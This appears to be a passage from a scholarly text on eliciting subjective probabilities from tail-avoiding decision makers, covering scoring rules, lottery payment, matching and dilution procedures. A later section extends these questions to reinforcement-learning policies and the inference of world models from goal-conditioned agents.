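For any report r below ½, Ann gets less money if the event happens than if it does not. If she gives the event a probability of 0.01 or 0.04, then as a quantile maximiser she ignores the possibility that it happens and values her report at 1 − r², which is highest at r = 0. If she gives it a probability of 0.3, both outcomes are likelier than 5%, so she values a report at the lower of its two payments, which is highest at r = ½, where the payments are equal. She therefore reports 0 for every belief below 5%, ½ for every belief from 5% to 95%, and 1 for every belief above 95%.

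The expected-shortfall agent gives the event a weight of p/α when it is the worse outcome for her and p is below α. Her score for a report is the expected payment above with p/α in place of p, so her best report is p/α, up to a limit of ½, which she reaches at p = 0.05. The worst-case agent chooses the report that makes the two payments equal, whatever she believes, unless she considers the event impossible or certain.

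Andersen and colleagues propose correcting reports for risk attitude. They gave 140 subjects a scoring-rule task and choices between lotteries with known chances, then estimated risk attitudes and beliefs together. The corrected beliefs differed significantly from the raw reports under both expected utility and rank-dependent utility. The same idea works for an expected-shortfall agent that reports less than ½, because multiplying the report by α gives p. It cannot work for a report of exactly ½, because both the quantile maximiser and the expected-shortfall agent could give that report with any belief from 5% to 95%.

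### Paying in chances of a prize

Experimenters can also remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets. Under *binary-lottery payment*, Ann's score is her percentage chance of winning a fixed prize, say $50. A report of 0.3 gives her a 51% chance of the $50 if the event happens and a 91% chance if it does not. The only possible outcomes are $50 and nothing, so if Ann maximises expected utility, the shape of her utility function no longer affects which report is best for her.

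The overall chance of *not* winning is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at r = p. Harrison and colleagues show that a rank-dependent agent also reports truthfully, provided that she combines the two stages into one overall chance and that her weighting function is strictly increasing. The weighting functions of all three tail-avoiding agents have flat stretches, so they do not meet that condition.

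| True belief | Best reports, quantile | Best reports, expected shortfall | Best reports, worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | anything up to 0.21 | 0.01 | anything |
| 0.04 | anything up to about 0.15 | 0.04 | anything |
| 0.3 | anything | anything | anything |

The quantile maximiser only wants to keep her chance of missing the prize below 5%. If she believes the event's probability is 0.01, any report up to 0.21 achieves this. If she believes it is 0.3, no report does, since even reporting truthfully leaves her with a 21% chance of winning nothing.

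When the expected-shortfall agent's chance of missing the prize is below 10%, she wants to reduce it further, so she reports the truth when she thinks the event is unlikely. For a belief of 0.3, she too finds every report worthless, but the experimenter can fix this by multiplying the penalty by 0.1. The chance of missing the prize is then a tenth of the expression above, which is 2.1% for a truthful report and 7% for the worst possible one. All these chances are below α, so she strictly prefers to tell the truth. The experimenter does not need to know α, only a number no higher than α to use as the multiplier. Scaling cannot help with the quantile maximiser, who would be content with any report up to about 0.84 with the same factor and belief.

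Harrison and colleagues tested binary-lottery payment with a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls. They set the number of red balls by secretly drawing a ball from a second cage, which held balls numbered 1 to 99. Each subject watched the first cage spin ten times, then made a single report of the probability of drawing red. The researchers used the quadratic rule to pay 68 subjects in dollars, up to $50, and 70 in chances of winning $50.

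Reports were on average 14.2 points away from 50 in the dollar group and 18.7 in the lottery group, as expected if paying in chances weakens the pull towards 50. The average distance from the true number of red balls was 15.2 points in the dollar group and 12.8 in the lottery group. After correction for risk aversion, the dollar group's reports did not differ significantly from the lottery group's raw reports. Pure quantile maximisers with a low τ would all have reported 50 in the dollar group if they gave red a probability between τ and 1 − τ, so most of these subjects were probably not pure quantile maximisers with a low τ. The experiment did not involve rare events, which matter most for insurance against catastrophe.

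Other evidence on this form of payment is less encouraging. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson asked people to report a probability that the experimenters had already told them. When participants had clear information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), the same researchers found that explaining the incentives increased false reports. When people chose directly among the payment schemes that different reports would earn, most did not choose the one that theory says is best. People can depart from the theory in this way without guarding against bad outcomes, so a few odd reports are not enough to infer a decision rule.

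### Matching probabilities and Karni's mechanism

The agent has less to calculate when she compares an event directly with a known chance. Savage's theory has no known chances, so the observer must add them. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, extend his setting with an outside source of unambiguous events, which could be spins of a fair wheel. Ann's matching probability for a fire is then the known chance of winning a prize that makes the gamble worth as much to her as a bet that pays the same prize if there is a fire.

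Edi Karni's 2009 mechanism rewards an accurate answer in the same way as Bose and Daripa's procedure, but uses a single report. Ann reports r, and the experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is at most r, she gets the bet on the fire. If z is higher, she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with chance z. An agent that always prefers a higher chance of the prize does best to report the truth.

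Healy presents the mechanism as a list of 100 choices. In each row Ann chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a known chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The experimenter pays out one randomly chosen row. Healy shows that the list needs a weaker assumption than binary-lottery payment by the quadratic rule. It works as long as improving Ann's choice in any row makes the whole package better for her, even if she doesn't combine subjective and known chances into one number. According to *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists*, no method can elicit the same information as several known lists of this kind under weaker assumptions.

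These assumptions are still too strong for a quantile maximiser, who places no value on a chance of the prize of 95% or less. Whether she thinks the probability of a fire is 0.3, 0.04 or 0.01, she is indifferent between the two options in every row up to 95%, so any report from 0 to 0.95 is as good for her as the truth. The payment gives her no reason to answer accurately, though she may still do so out of habit or honesty.

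Using losses instead of prizes helps only one of the two agents. Suppose Ann has to choose between losing 1,000 if there is a fire and losing 1,000 with known chance z.

- The quantile maximiser's choices again show only on which side of τ her belief lies. If she believes 0.01, the fire ties with every known chance below 5%.
- The expected-shortfall agent multiplies each chance by 1/α, up to a maximum of 1. Below α, the factor is the same on both sides and cancels, so she matches a belief of 0.01 with a known chance of 1%, and a belief of 0.04 with 4%. If she believes 0.3, every known chance of 10% or more ties with the fire.

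Matching works for expected shortfall when the stakes are losses and the event's probability is below α. When the stakes are prizes, it works only if the event's probability is above 1 − α, which is 90% when α is 10%.

People may also care about more than the money. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters: Controlling for Control* gives the example of someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but would rather bet on herself than on a random device with a 70% chance of winning. In its experiments, the matching method overstated subjects' beliefs about themselves by 18% because subjects preferred bets they could influence. An agent averse to unknown odds will instead tend to understate the chance of winning.

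### Lists that recover a whole distribution

Many beliefs are about quantities, such as the size of a loss, rather than single events. Leo and Stelnicki (2025), in *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs*, propose *quantile price lists* for these. To find the 75% quantile of a person's belief about the distance from Los Angeles to San Diego, they would repeatedly offer her a choice between a 75% chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the distance is below some number of miles, changing the number each time. If she takes the bet at 300 miles but not at 200, her 75% quantile lies between the two. The quantile describes her belief, and she need not rank acts by quantiles for the method to work.

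The method works badly if Ann maximises a quantile, because Leo and Stelnicki assume that a higher known chance of the prize is always strictly better. Ann finds a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 equally worthless. She also finds the bet worthless unless she thinks it has more than a 95% chance of winning, so she has the same reason to switch, or not to, on the lists for all three quantiles. Replacing the known chance with a sure $1 would reveal one point of her distribution, her 95% quantile, because she would take the bet only when she thought it had more than a 95% chance of winning.

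Leo and Stelnicki tried their lists on 158 participants at Ohio State University, asking them how many of 20 students had passed a maths test. They used three lists of 21 rows each, for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They excluded 27% of participants, whose quantiles were in the wrong order or who always took the known chance, even over a certain $10. Only 4% switched at the same row in all three lists. For 44% of participants, the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles extended on both sides beyond the range implied by their stated chance of a single student passing, perhaps because they were unsure how hard the test was.

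Another approach avoids known chances. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, asked 82 students in Rotterdam to choose between winning €50 if the temperature on a coming January day was below z and winning it if the temperature was above z. Someone who is indifferent presumably thinks the two are equally likely, so z is the median of her belief. This holds even if she distorts probabilities, as long as the distortion function is strictly increasing. The average median for Rotterdam was 2.60°C with a €50 prize and 2.57°C with a €10 prize. For New York, the averages were 0.23°C and −0.21°C, respectively.

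A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05 would be indifferent for every z between her own 5% and 95% quantiles, because neither bet would be likely enough to win. An observer who took any such z as her median could be wrong by almost the full width of her distribution. Abdellaoui and colleagues let students answer "no preference", but they did so in only 0.8% of the lists, which again suggests that few of them ranked these bets by a low quantile.

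### Adding a known chance of loss

Every method so far fails when the chances it compares lie on a flat stretch of the agent's weighting function. The observer can avoid this by combining the event with a randomising device and raising the device's chance of loss until the total chance of loss reaches the point where the agent changes her choice. The device serves as the third event in Rostek's construction, except that the observer knows its probability.

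The procedure can begin with ten flips of a fair coin. These have 1,024 equally likely sequences, so a gamble that loses on any 51 of them has a 4.98% chance of losing. Ann must agree with these probabilities and regard the flips as independent of the event. At each of the four steps, she can refuse the gamble and get nothing.

1. *Find her cut-off for known chances.* Offer a gamble that loses 1,000 with device chance c and gains 100 otherwise. Raise c until she refuses. For a quantile maximiser, the cut-off is τ.
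2. *Offer the same gamble on the event alone.* If she refuses to lose 1,000 in a fire and gain 100 otherwise, she thinks a fire is at least as likely as the cut-off.
3. *Dilute a likely event.* If she refused, make her lose only if there is a fire *and* a device outcome of chance d occurs. The total chance of loss is pd. Raise d from zero until she refuses. At that point pd = c, so p = c/d.
4. *Top up an unlikely event.* If she accepted, make her lose if there is a fire, and also with device chance q if there isn't one. The total is p + (1 − p)q. Raise q until she refuses. At that point p = (c − q)/(1 − q).

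Suppose c = 0.05. If the quantile maximiser gives a fire a probability of 0.3, she starts to refuse when d reaches 0.167, and we recover her probability as 0.05/0.167 ≈ 0.3. If she gives it a probability of 0.01, she starts to refuse when q reaches 0.0404, and we recover her probability as (0.05 − 0.0404)/(1 − 0.0404) ≈ 0.01.

The expected-shortfall agent goes through the same steps, but its cut-off for a gain of G and a loss of L is αG/(G + L), which is 0.91% here.

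| True belief | Quantile (cut-off 5%) | Expected shortfall (cut-off 0.91%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | dilute, d = 0.167 | dilute, d = 0.030 |
| 0.04 | top up, q = 0.0104 | dilute, d = 0.227 |
| 0.01 | top up, q = 0.0404 | dilute, d = 0.909 |

The observer does not need to know which rule Ann follows, or her τ, α or utility function, because these affect the cut-off in the same way for known and unknown chances. The steps also work for an expected utility maximiser. They require only that Ann cares about the total chance of loss and not its source, and that she accepts the gamble when that chance is below some positive cut-off and refuses it when the chance is above.

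The observer can check part of this by also measuring the probability of no fire. If Ann believes the probability of a fire is 0.3, she should refuse a loss on "no fire" when d reaches 0.0714, which gives 0.7. If the two figures add up to more than 1, that would suggest she is averse to unknown odds, and the observer should elicit a set of priors instead of a single probability. The observer can also move the loss to different coin sequences with the same total chance. If her cut-off changes, she does not regard the flips as fair and independent of the fire.

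### How many questions, and how much noise?

The observer can find each cut-off by halving the range with every question. Ten questions locate τ between 51/1,024 and 52/1,024, and ten more locate d between 170/1,024 and 171/1,024. Ann's probability for a fire is then between 51/171 and 52/170, or 0.298 and 0.306. If her probability is instead 0.01, the same twenty questions, plus the one in step 2, narrow it to between 0.0092 and 0.0112.

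The number of questions grows slowly as events become rarer. For an event with a probability of one in a million, finding each cut-off to a similar relative precision takes 24 questions and a device with 24 coin flips.

The bigger problem is noise. When the event is rarer than τ, the observer calculates its probability from a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the observer measures q correctly but measures Ann's τ as 5.2% instead of 5%.

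| True belief | Inferred belief |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.312 |
| 0.01 | 0.0121 |
| 0.001 | 0.0031 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0021 |

The inferred probability is 4% too high for the most likely event and about two thousand times too high for the rarest. An error in the other direction would make the inferred probabilities of the last two events negative.

Repeating the measurements helps if the errors average out. If each measured cut-off has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the observer must measure each cut-off about 900 times to estimate a probability of one in a thousand with a standard error of 10%. For a probability of one in a million, they would need to measure each about 900 million times. The people who completed Leo and Stelnicki's lists were far less consistent than this example assumes.

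The expected-shortfall agent is easier to measure, because the observer can lower her cut-off by changing the stakes. If she stands to gain 1 or lose 999, her cut-off is only 0.01%. An event with a probability of 0.1% is then ten times as likely as the cut-off requires, so the observer can dilute it instead of topping it up. With dilution, a 4% error in the cut-off causes only a 4% error in p. Matching losses directly against known chances also works for this agent.

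Changing the stakes does not move a quantile maximiser's cut-off, but the observer can sometimes use a more likely event instead. If Ann believes that 100 similar factories each have an independent 0.001 chance of burning down, she gives "at least one of them burns" a probability of 9.5%. This probability is above τ, so the observer can dilute the event. If the observer measured τ as 5.2%, the estimate for each factory would then be 0.00104 instead of 0.0031. This works only if Ann believes the fires are independent and equally likely, which is hard to verify for most catastrophes.

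### Paying for one answer out of many

Experimenters usually ask many questions and then carry out one of the subject's choices, picked at random. *Explaining the BDM*, which covers Karni's mechanism among others, argues that such schemes reward honesty as long as subjects never choose dominated gambles. It adds that the schemes do not require expected utility unless subjects also reduce compound lotteries, which means combining all the stages into a single set of overall chances. A tail-avoiding agent that combines the stages this way can have little reason to answer any one question carefully.

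In the first step of the procedure, suppose the experimenter asks Ann for the cut-off x below which she will accept the gamble, then draws the chance of loss c at random between 0 and 1. Her overall chance of losing 1,000 is x²/2. This stays below 5% for any x up to about 0.316, so a quantile maximiser does as well with any cut-off in that range as with her true one. An expected-shortfall agent sets her cut-off at zero, because the bad cases now include losses and refusals but no gains. Offered the same gambles one at a time, the two agents would have revealed cut-offs of 5% and 0.91%, respectively.

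Halving the range can also reward false answers, because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Leo and Stelnicki give an example in which a person's belief is spread evenly between 10 and 70, and three successive bets are meant to find its median. If she answers honestly, she has about a 65% chance of winning the bet the experimenter picks for payment. By answering the first question falsely, she can make the later bets easier and raise that chance to about 74%. Ann could similarly refuse early gambles she would like, so that the observer offers her safer ones.

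A fixed list of questions prevents steering, but covering the range from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth of a percentage point then takes about 1,000 questions instead of ten. Carrying out every choice would remove the lottery over questions, but an agent that looks ahead might then judge all the gambles as one portfolio. The observer gets the cleanest answers when Ann faces one real gamble on each separate occasion and does not expect another, or when the agent considers each choice on its own.

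### When τ is zero

The worst-case agent refuses at the first step, however small the chance of loss. A gamble that loses 1,000 on one sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of loss, and she refuses it as she would an even chance of the same loss. She has no cut-off to compare with the event. Diluting the fire leaves its chance of causing a loss above zero, so she refuses, and topping it up adds another reason to refuse. The observer still learns only which events she considers impossible.

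The observer cannot be sure that τ is exactly zero. An agent who refuses a one-in-a-billion chance of loss might accept one in a trillion, which the observer can test with 40 coin flips. If she accepts, the procedure can in principle recover all her probabilities. But for any event likelier than one in a billion, the observer must make the loss also depend on enough coin flips to bring its chance down to about her cut-off. This works only if she takes differences between such small chances seriously and trusts the coin to be fair over that many flips.

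## Policies produced by machine learning: which conditions for uniqueness fail

An observer can use gambles to elicit an agent's beliefs only if the agent can respond to them, and many agents produced by machine learning never encounter a gamble. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The result is a *policy*, a function that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An observer can give the policy a situation and record what it does, but the policy does not rank the options it did not choose.

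The results that recover a unique probability rely on five conditions, and a learned policy can fail any of them.

| Condition | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| A complete ranking of acts | Savage's P1, Rostek's ordering axiom, Neth's axioms for two-prize bets |
| Finely divisible events | Savage's P6, Rostek's Event Continuity, insurance prices under expected shortfall |
| Acts that put any outcome in any state | all the theorems |
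| One stable τ or α | Rostek's theorem, insurance prices |
| Choices that express preferences in every situation | all the theorems |

### One action per situation

Suppose a warehouse robot can take its load up a ramp where it sometimes slips, wait for a lift, or go the long way round, and it takes the ramp. The observer learns that the robot ranks the ramp at least as high as the other routes, but not how it ranks the lift against the long way round. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, contrast this with Savage's theorem, which assumes a preference order over all acts. The observer could close the ramp and see which of the other two routes the robot takes, provided the policy still behaves sensibly with the ramp closed.

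An observer can learn more from a policy that randomises. Some training methods add a reward for unpredictability, known as entropy regularisation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the optimal policy under such a reward takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ is the strength of the regularisation. If the robot takes the ramp 70% of the time, the lift 20% and the long way 10%, the observer can rank all three routes and infer that the ramp's long-run value is λ·ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25λ, higher than the lift's.

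An observer can learn little from action frequencies without knowing that the policy has this form. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a policy that picks every action with equal probability, although a program can act at random without learning anything.

### Missing events and missing acts

A simulated environment may have only a few dozen states, and with so few, an agent's choices can fit very different probabilities, as the three-state examples showed. The observer can address this for people by adding a coin, but that works for a learned policy only if it learned the coin's odds in training. There is no reason to expect a robot that has never encountered a randomising device to treat one as fair.

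Savage's acts can also assign any outcome to any state, such as ruin if there is a strike and a dollar otherwise. The robot's actions have only the consequences its environment gives them. For example, none of its routes breaks the load exactly when it rains in another city. An observer who controls the simulator could program such a route, but the policy was fitted to the old consequences and would go on choosing as before. Retraining would fit the policy to the new consequences, but might also change the beliefs the observer wanted to measure.

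*Goal-conditioned* policies take a goal as a second input, so the observer can change what counts as success without retraining. They come closest to Savage's agent, and the strongest positive results concern them.

### Situations that training never reached

A policy returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Its actions on those unfamiliar inputs may be accidents of how the program extrapolates, and this is most likely in rare catastrophes. If each episode (one complete run of the task) has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 training episodes include none.

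*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what may fill the gap. The researchers built agents that plan with transition frequencies from random exploration of a world with 20 states. Where an agent had never tried an action in some state, they gave it a uniform distribution over the next state, which assigns a 5% probability to each of the 20 states, however dangerous or harmless. An observer who recovered this 5% would have measured the agent's belief correctly, but the number would come from a programmer's default.

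An observer may find that several models of the world fit an agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions the agent might take in a changed environment, given that uncertainty.

### Caution that changes during an episode

An agent can have a fixed α for the whole episode and still seem to use a different α at each step. Suppose developers train the robot to maximise the expected shortfall of its total reward, with α = 0.1. In 90% of episodes it earns 100. In the other 10%, a storm floods the warehouse. The robot can then abandon its load and lose 50, or try to save it, with an even chance of losing 80 or nothing.

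| | Abandon the load | Try to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 10% of all episodes | −50 | −40 |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases once the storm has begun | −50 | −80 |

The storms make up the worst 10% of episodes, so the robot maximises its average result in a storm and tries to save the load. An observer who applied α = 0.1 to that step alone would expect the robot to abandon the load, and would have to explain its choice by its beliefs. If the robot gave the loss of 80 a probability p below 0.1, the gamble's expected shortfall would be −800p, which is better than −50 only when p is below 6.25%. The observer would therefore conclude that the robot gives the loss a probability below 6.25%, when it actually gives it 50%.

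Decision theorists call such an objective *time-inconsistent* because the plan that is best at the start may not look best once part of it has been carried out. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe a theorem that shows how the objective changes during an episode. The expected shortfall of an episode is a weighted average of the expected shortfalls from each possible next state, each taken at its own level. A state's level is α times the factor by which the most pessimistic reweighting multiplies that state's probability. In the example, the reweighting raises the probability of a storm from 10% to 100%, a factor of 10, so the level in the storm is 1 and the robot acts as if it were risk-neutral. The factor for good weather is 0. If the robot also had choices to make in good weather, and none could lead to a result as bad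 as a storm, its objective would be the same whatever it chose, and an observer could learn nothing from those choices.

The observer may also need to know what happened earlier. An agent that maximises expected reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and does not randomise. According to *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an agent that maximises a quantile or expected shortfall may have no such policy. It might cross the ramp after a good morning and avoid it after a bad one, even though its beliefs about the ramp have not changed.

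Even the developers may not know which α their policy follows. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2015 that adds the current risk level to the state, and Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to the algorithm's scores, which can overstate a policy's expected shortfall. They also construct an environment in which no single policy that uses this expanded state is optimal for every starting α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each α.

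Developers can avoid the inconsistency by applying expected shortfall again at every step, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls *dynamic* risk. The optimal policy then depends only on the current state, but the caution compounds across steps. Suppose a storm has a 10% probability, a breakdown after a storm also has a 10% probability, and the robot loses 80 if both happen and 0 otherwise. The loss happens in 1% of episodes, so the expected shortfall over whole episodes is −8. Applied step by step, it is −80, the value a worst-case agent would give. An observer who mistook one objective for the other could misjudge the robot's beliefs by a factor of ten.

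### Richens's either-or goals

Richens and colleagues show that an environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from a sufficiently capable agent's policy, even though the policy gives only the agent's top choice. Their environment has finitely many states and actions, with a fixed probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and goal-conditioned. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the ramp, cross it, then return", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

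They assume that the agent is competent instead of assuming Savage's axioms. Competence means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best probability any policy could achieve. If δ = 0, the agent does as well as any policy could on each of these goals.

Let P be the probability that the robot slips when it crosses the ramp. To estimate it, the observer gives the robot a goal with two incompatible parts:

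- press a blue button now, then slip *at most* k times in N crossings; or
- press a red button now, then slip *more than* k times in N crossings.

Any two actions can serve as the buttons. The robot's first action commits it to one part of the goal, so the observer only needs to see that action. If X is the number of slips in N crossings, the best chance of success is Pr(X ≤ k) after pressing blue and Pr(X > k) after pressing red. A perfect agent presses red while k is small and switches to blue when k reaches the median number of slips. The observer raises k to find the value k* at which the robot switches, then estimates the chance P of a slip on each crossing as (k* − ½)/N.

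With P = 0.3 and N = 10, for example, the probability of at most two slips is 0.38 and of at most three is 0.65. The robot switches at k = 3, and the estimate is 0.25. With 100 crossings it switches at 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

Each crossing adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so N crossings give a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. For a goal depth of n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

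√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This falls to zero as n grows, even for an agent that usually fails, as long as δ is below 1.

### Rare transitions and irreversible ones

Richens and colleagues note that the bound is much weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, it is 0.014, which is larger than P. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, the observer would need an n of about 19,800, or 9,900 crossings. For an event with a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% of that probability would require a goal with about 200 million sub-goals.

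A perfect agent does better than the bound because its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. But its choices show that it thinks slips are possible only if there are enough crossings to make a slip more likely than not. With 50 crossings, it presses blue for every k for any P from 0 to 1.38%, so an agent that thinks slips are impossible makes the same choices as one that gives them a probability of 1%. Telling these two agents apart takes 69 crossings, or about 693,000 if the second agent's probability is one in a million. A less competent agent may never have learned the difference. For any finite n, or any δ above 0, an agent may be able to ignore some rare transitions and still meet the competence condition.

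The method also relies on repetition. The robot must be able to slip, recover and return to the ramp, so every state must be reachable from every other. A crash that destroys the robot violates this assumption. The observer could instead offer the robot a choice between surviving N crossings and crashing within N, and vary N. A perfect agent with P = 0.01 would switch from surviving to crashing at 69 crossings. This test assumes that the robot would crash on purpose if told to, an odd assumption about an agent that guards against catastrophe.

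### Myopic agents and the agent's own model

Long goals are essential, because even a perfect policy gives no information about any transition probability if the agent is *myopic*. Richens and colleagues use this term for agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. To reach the far side of the ramp in one step, the robot needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there, not how likely that is. The proof supposes that all actions have the same consequences. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, so any policy fits any probability from 0 to 1. Savage's agent also makes one-step choices, but Savage can attach a prize to any event, whereas a myopic goal cannot make blue a bet on one outcome and red a bet on its opposite.

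The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, which a competent agent must in effect have learned. To recover something like the agent's own beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent comes within a factor of 1 − δ of the best possible success rate *according to its own model of the world*, whether or not that model is accurate. The same algorithm then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound.

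This is weaker than Savage's requirements, because the agent doesn't need to rank all acts and may plan imperfectly. But it assumes that the agent has a model, and it specifies the decision rule completely: the agent maximises the probability of success, which is Roy's rule with failure as the catastrophe. The original theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

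Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, then compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

| Goal depth | Mean error after 500 steps of training | Mean error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
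| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition, but the average error still fell as goal depth increased. Increasing the depth beyond about 100 hardly reduced the error further. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, which they had estimated from limited experience, rather than in the beliefs inferred from deep goals. The agents were built to maximise their chance of success, so the experiment did not test the method on any other decision rule.

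### Either-or goals for agents that avoid bad tails

A worst-case agent compares the two parts of the goal by their worst outcomes. If it gives a slip any probability strictly between 0 and 1, then for every k from 0 to N − 1, both "at most k slips" and "more than k slips" can fail. The worst outcome is therefore failure in both cases, and the agent is indifferent between them. Its switching point depends only on how it breaks ties, so the estimate is 0 if it favours blue and almost 1 if it favours red.

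A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05 values a part only if its chance of success is above 95%, and an expected-shortfall agent with α = 0.1 values it only if that chance is above 90%. The table gives their choices when P = 0.3 and N = 100.

| Agent | Presses red | Indifferent | Presses blue | Possible estimates of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the chance of success | k up to 29 | never | k from 30 | 0.295 |
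| Expected shortfall, α = 0.1 | k up to 23 | 24 to 35 | k from 36 | 0.235 to 0.355 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.05 | k up to 22 | 23 to 37 | k from 38 | 0.225 to 0.375 |
| Worst outcome | never | 0 to 99 | k = 100 | 0 to 0.995 |

More crossings narrow the range for both middle agents, because the proportion of slips becomes more predictable. With 10,000 crossings, the quantile maximiser's estimate must lie between about 0.292 and 0.308. Repetition therefore helps the observer compare chances that the agent would otherwise treat alike, much as a third event does in Rostek's proof.

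The observer could also add a device that fulfils the goal anyway in 90% of cases. A part that would fail with probability f on its own now fails with probability 0.1f. The expected-shortfall agent then values the part at exactly 1 − f, and the quantile maximiser values it only if f is below ½, so both switch at the median, just like an agent that maximises its chance of success. This works only if the policy has learned the device's odds, and it doesn't help with the worst-case agent, because 0.1f is positive whenever f is.

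### Random policies and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that randomise, but only when δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses its button by a coin toss, and then does its best, succeeds half the time at every either-or goal. This is at least half of the best possible rate, so the agent meets the competence condition with δ = ½ even though its choice of button reveals nothing. A worst-case agent that breaks ties at random could behave this way. The paper also covers environments that the agent only partly observes, and requires competence at fewer goals than the original theorem did.

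Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence at every goal with competence on average, and treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, it loses a share

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the best possible success rate. When the better side wins 75% of the time, for instance, an agent that loses 5% of the achievable success must pick the worse side 7.5% of the time. Low average losses therefore force the agent to bet correctly wherever the odds are clearly unequal. Nayebi's estimate adds up the probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all k, instead of looking for a single switch.

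The guarantee also bounds only the average error over all the transitions in the environment, so it is weaker for rare catastrophes. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the agent is wrong by 0.5 about one of them, the average error rises by only 0.00025. When the agent cannot see the full state, low losses no longer identify the underlying transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Low losses still require the agent's memory to distinguish histories with clearly different predictions, as long as the goals test those predictions. If no goal depended on whether a catastrophe would happen, the observer can learn nothing about the agent's view of it from good performance.

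### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues doubt that any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test each transition separately, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

Their test offers a choice between slipping *exactly* r times and exactly r + 1 times in N crossings. The first is more likely when P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so a perfect agent's choices place P between two neighbouring points on a grid with spacing 1/(N + 1). The error is at most

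1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For a perfect agent and P = 0.01, reaching an error of 0.001 takes 499 crossings, compared with 9,900 under the bound of Richens and colleagues. With δ = 0.1, the second term stays at about 0.0012 however many crossings the observer allows.

This greater precision does not extend to tail-avoiding agents. When P = 0.3 and N = 100, no exact number of slips has a probability above 9%. The quantile maximiser and the expected-shortfall agent both see no value in any goal that requires an exact number of slips, so they are indifferent among these goals.

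The procedure also needs the true value of P, or a good estimate of it, so it cannot be used for a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows. The procedure certifies a transition only if P lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. It therefore tests whether the agent is right, and when the test fails, Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion, because the fault could lie in the agent's planning or in its model. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the objects lay at uncertified ones.

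Another of their theorems explains why they want an outside check. If a policy does badly at a set of goals in the real environment, it does well at them under some other model of the environment. An observer who assumed the agent plans well given its own beliefs could therefore attribute a false model to an agent that just plans badly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a policy and its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, as a reward function, from the policy and the environment. Researchers usually assume that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) includes the transition function in the assumed model of behaviour.

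Even then, the reward is not unique. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case: if every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal. Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised policy π. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

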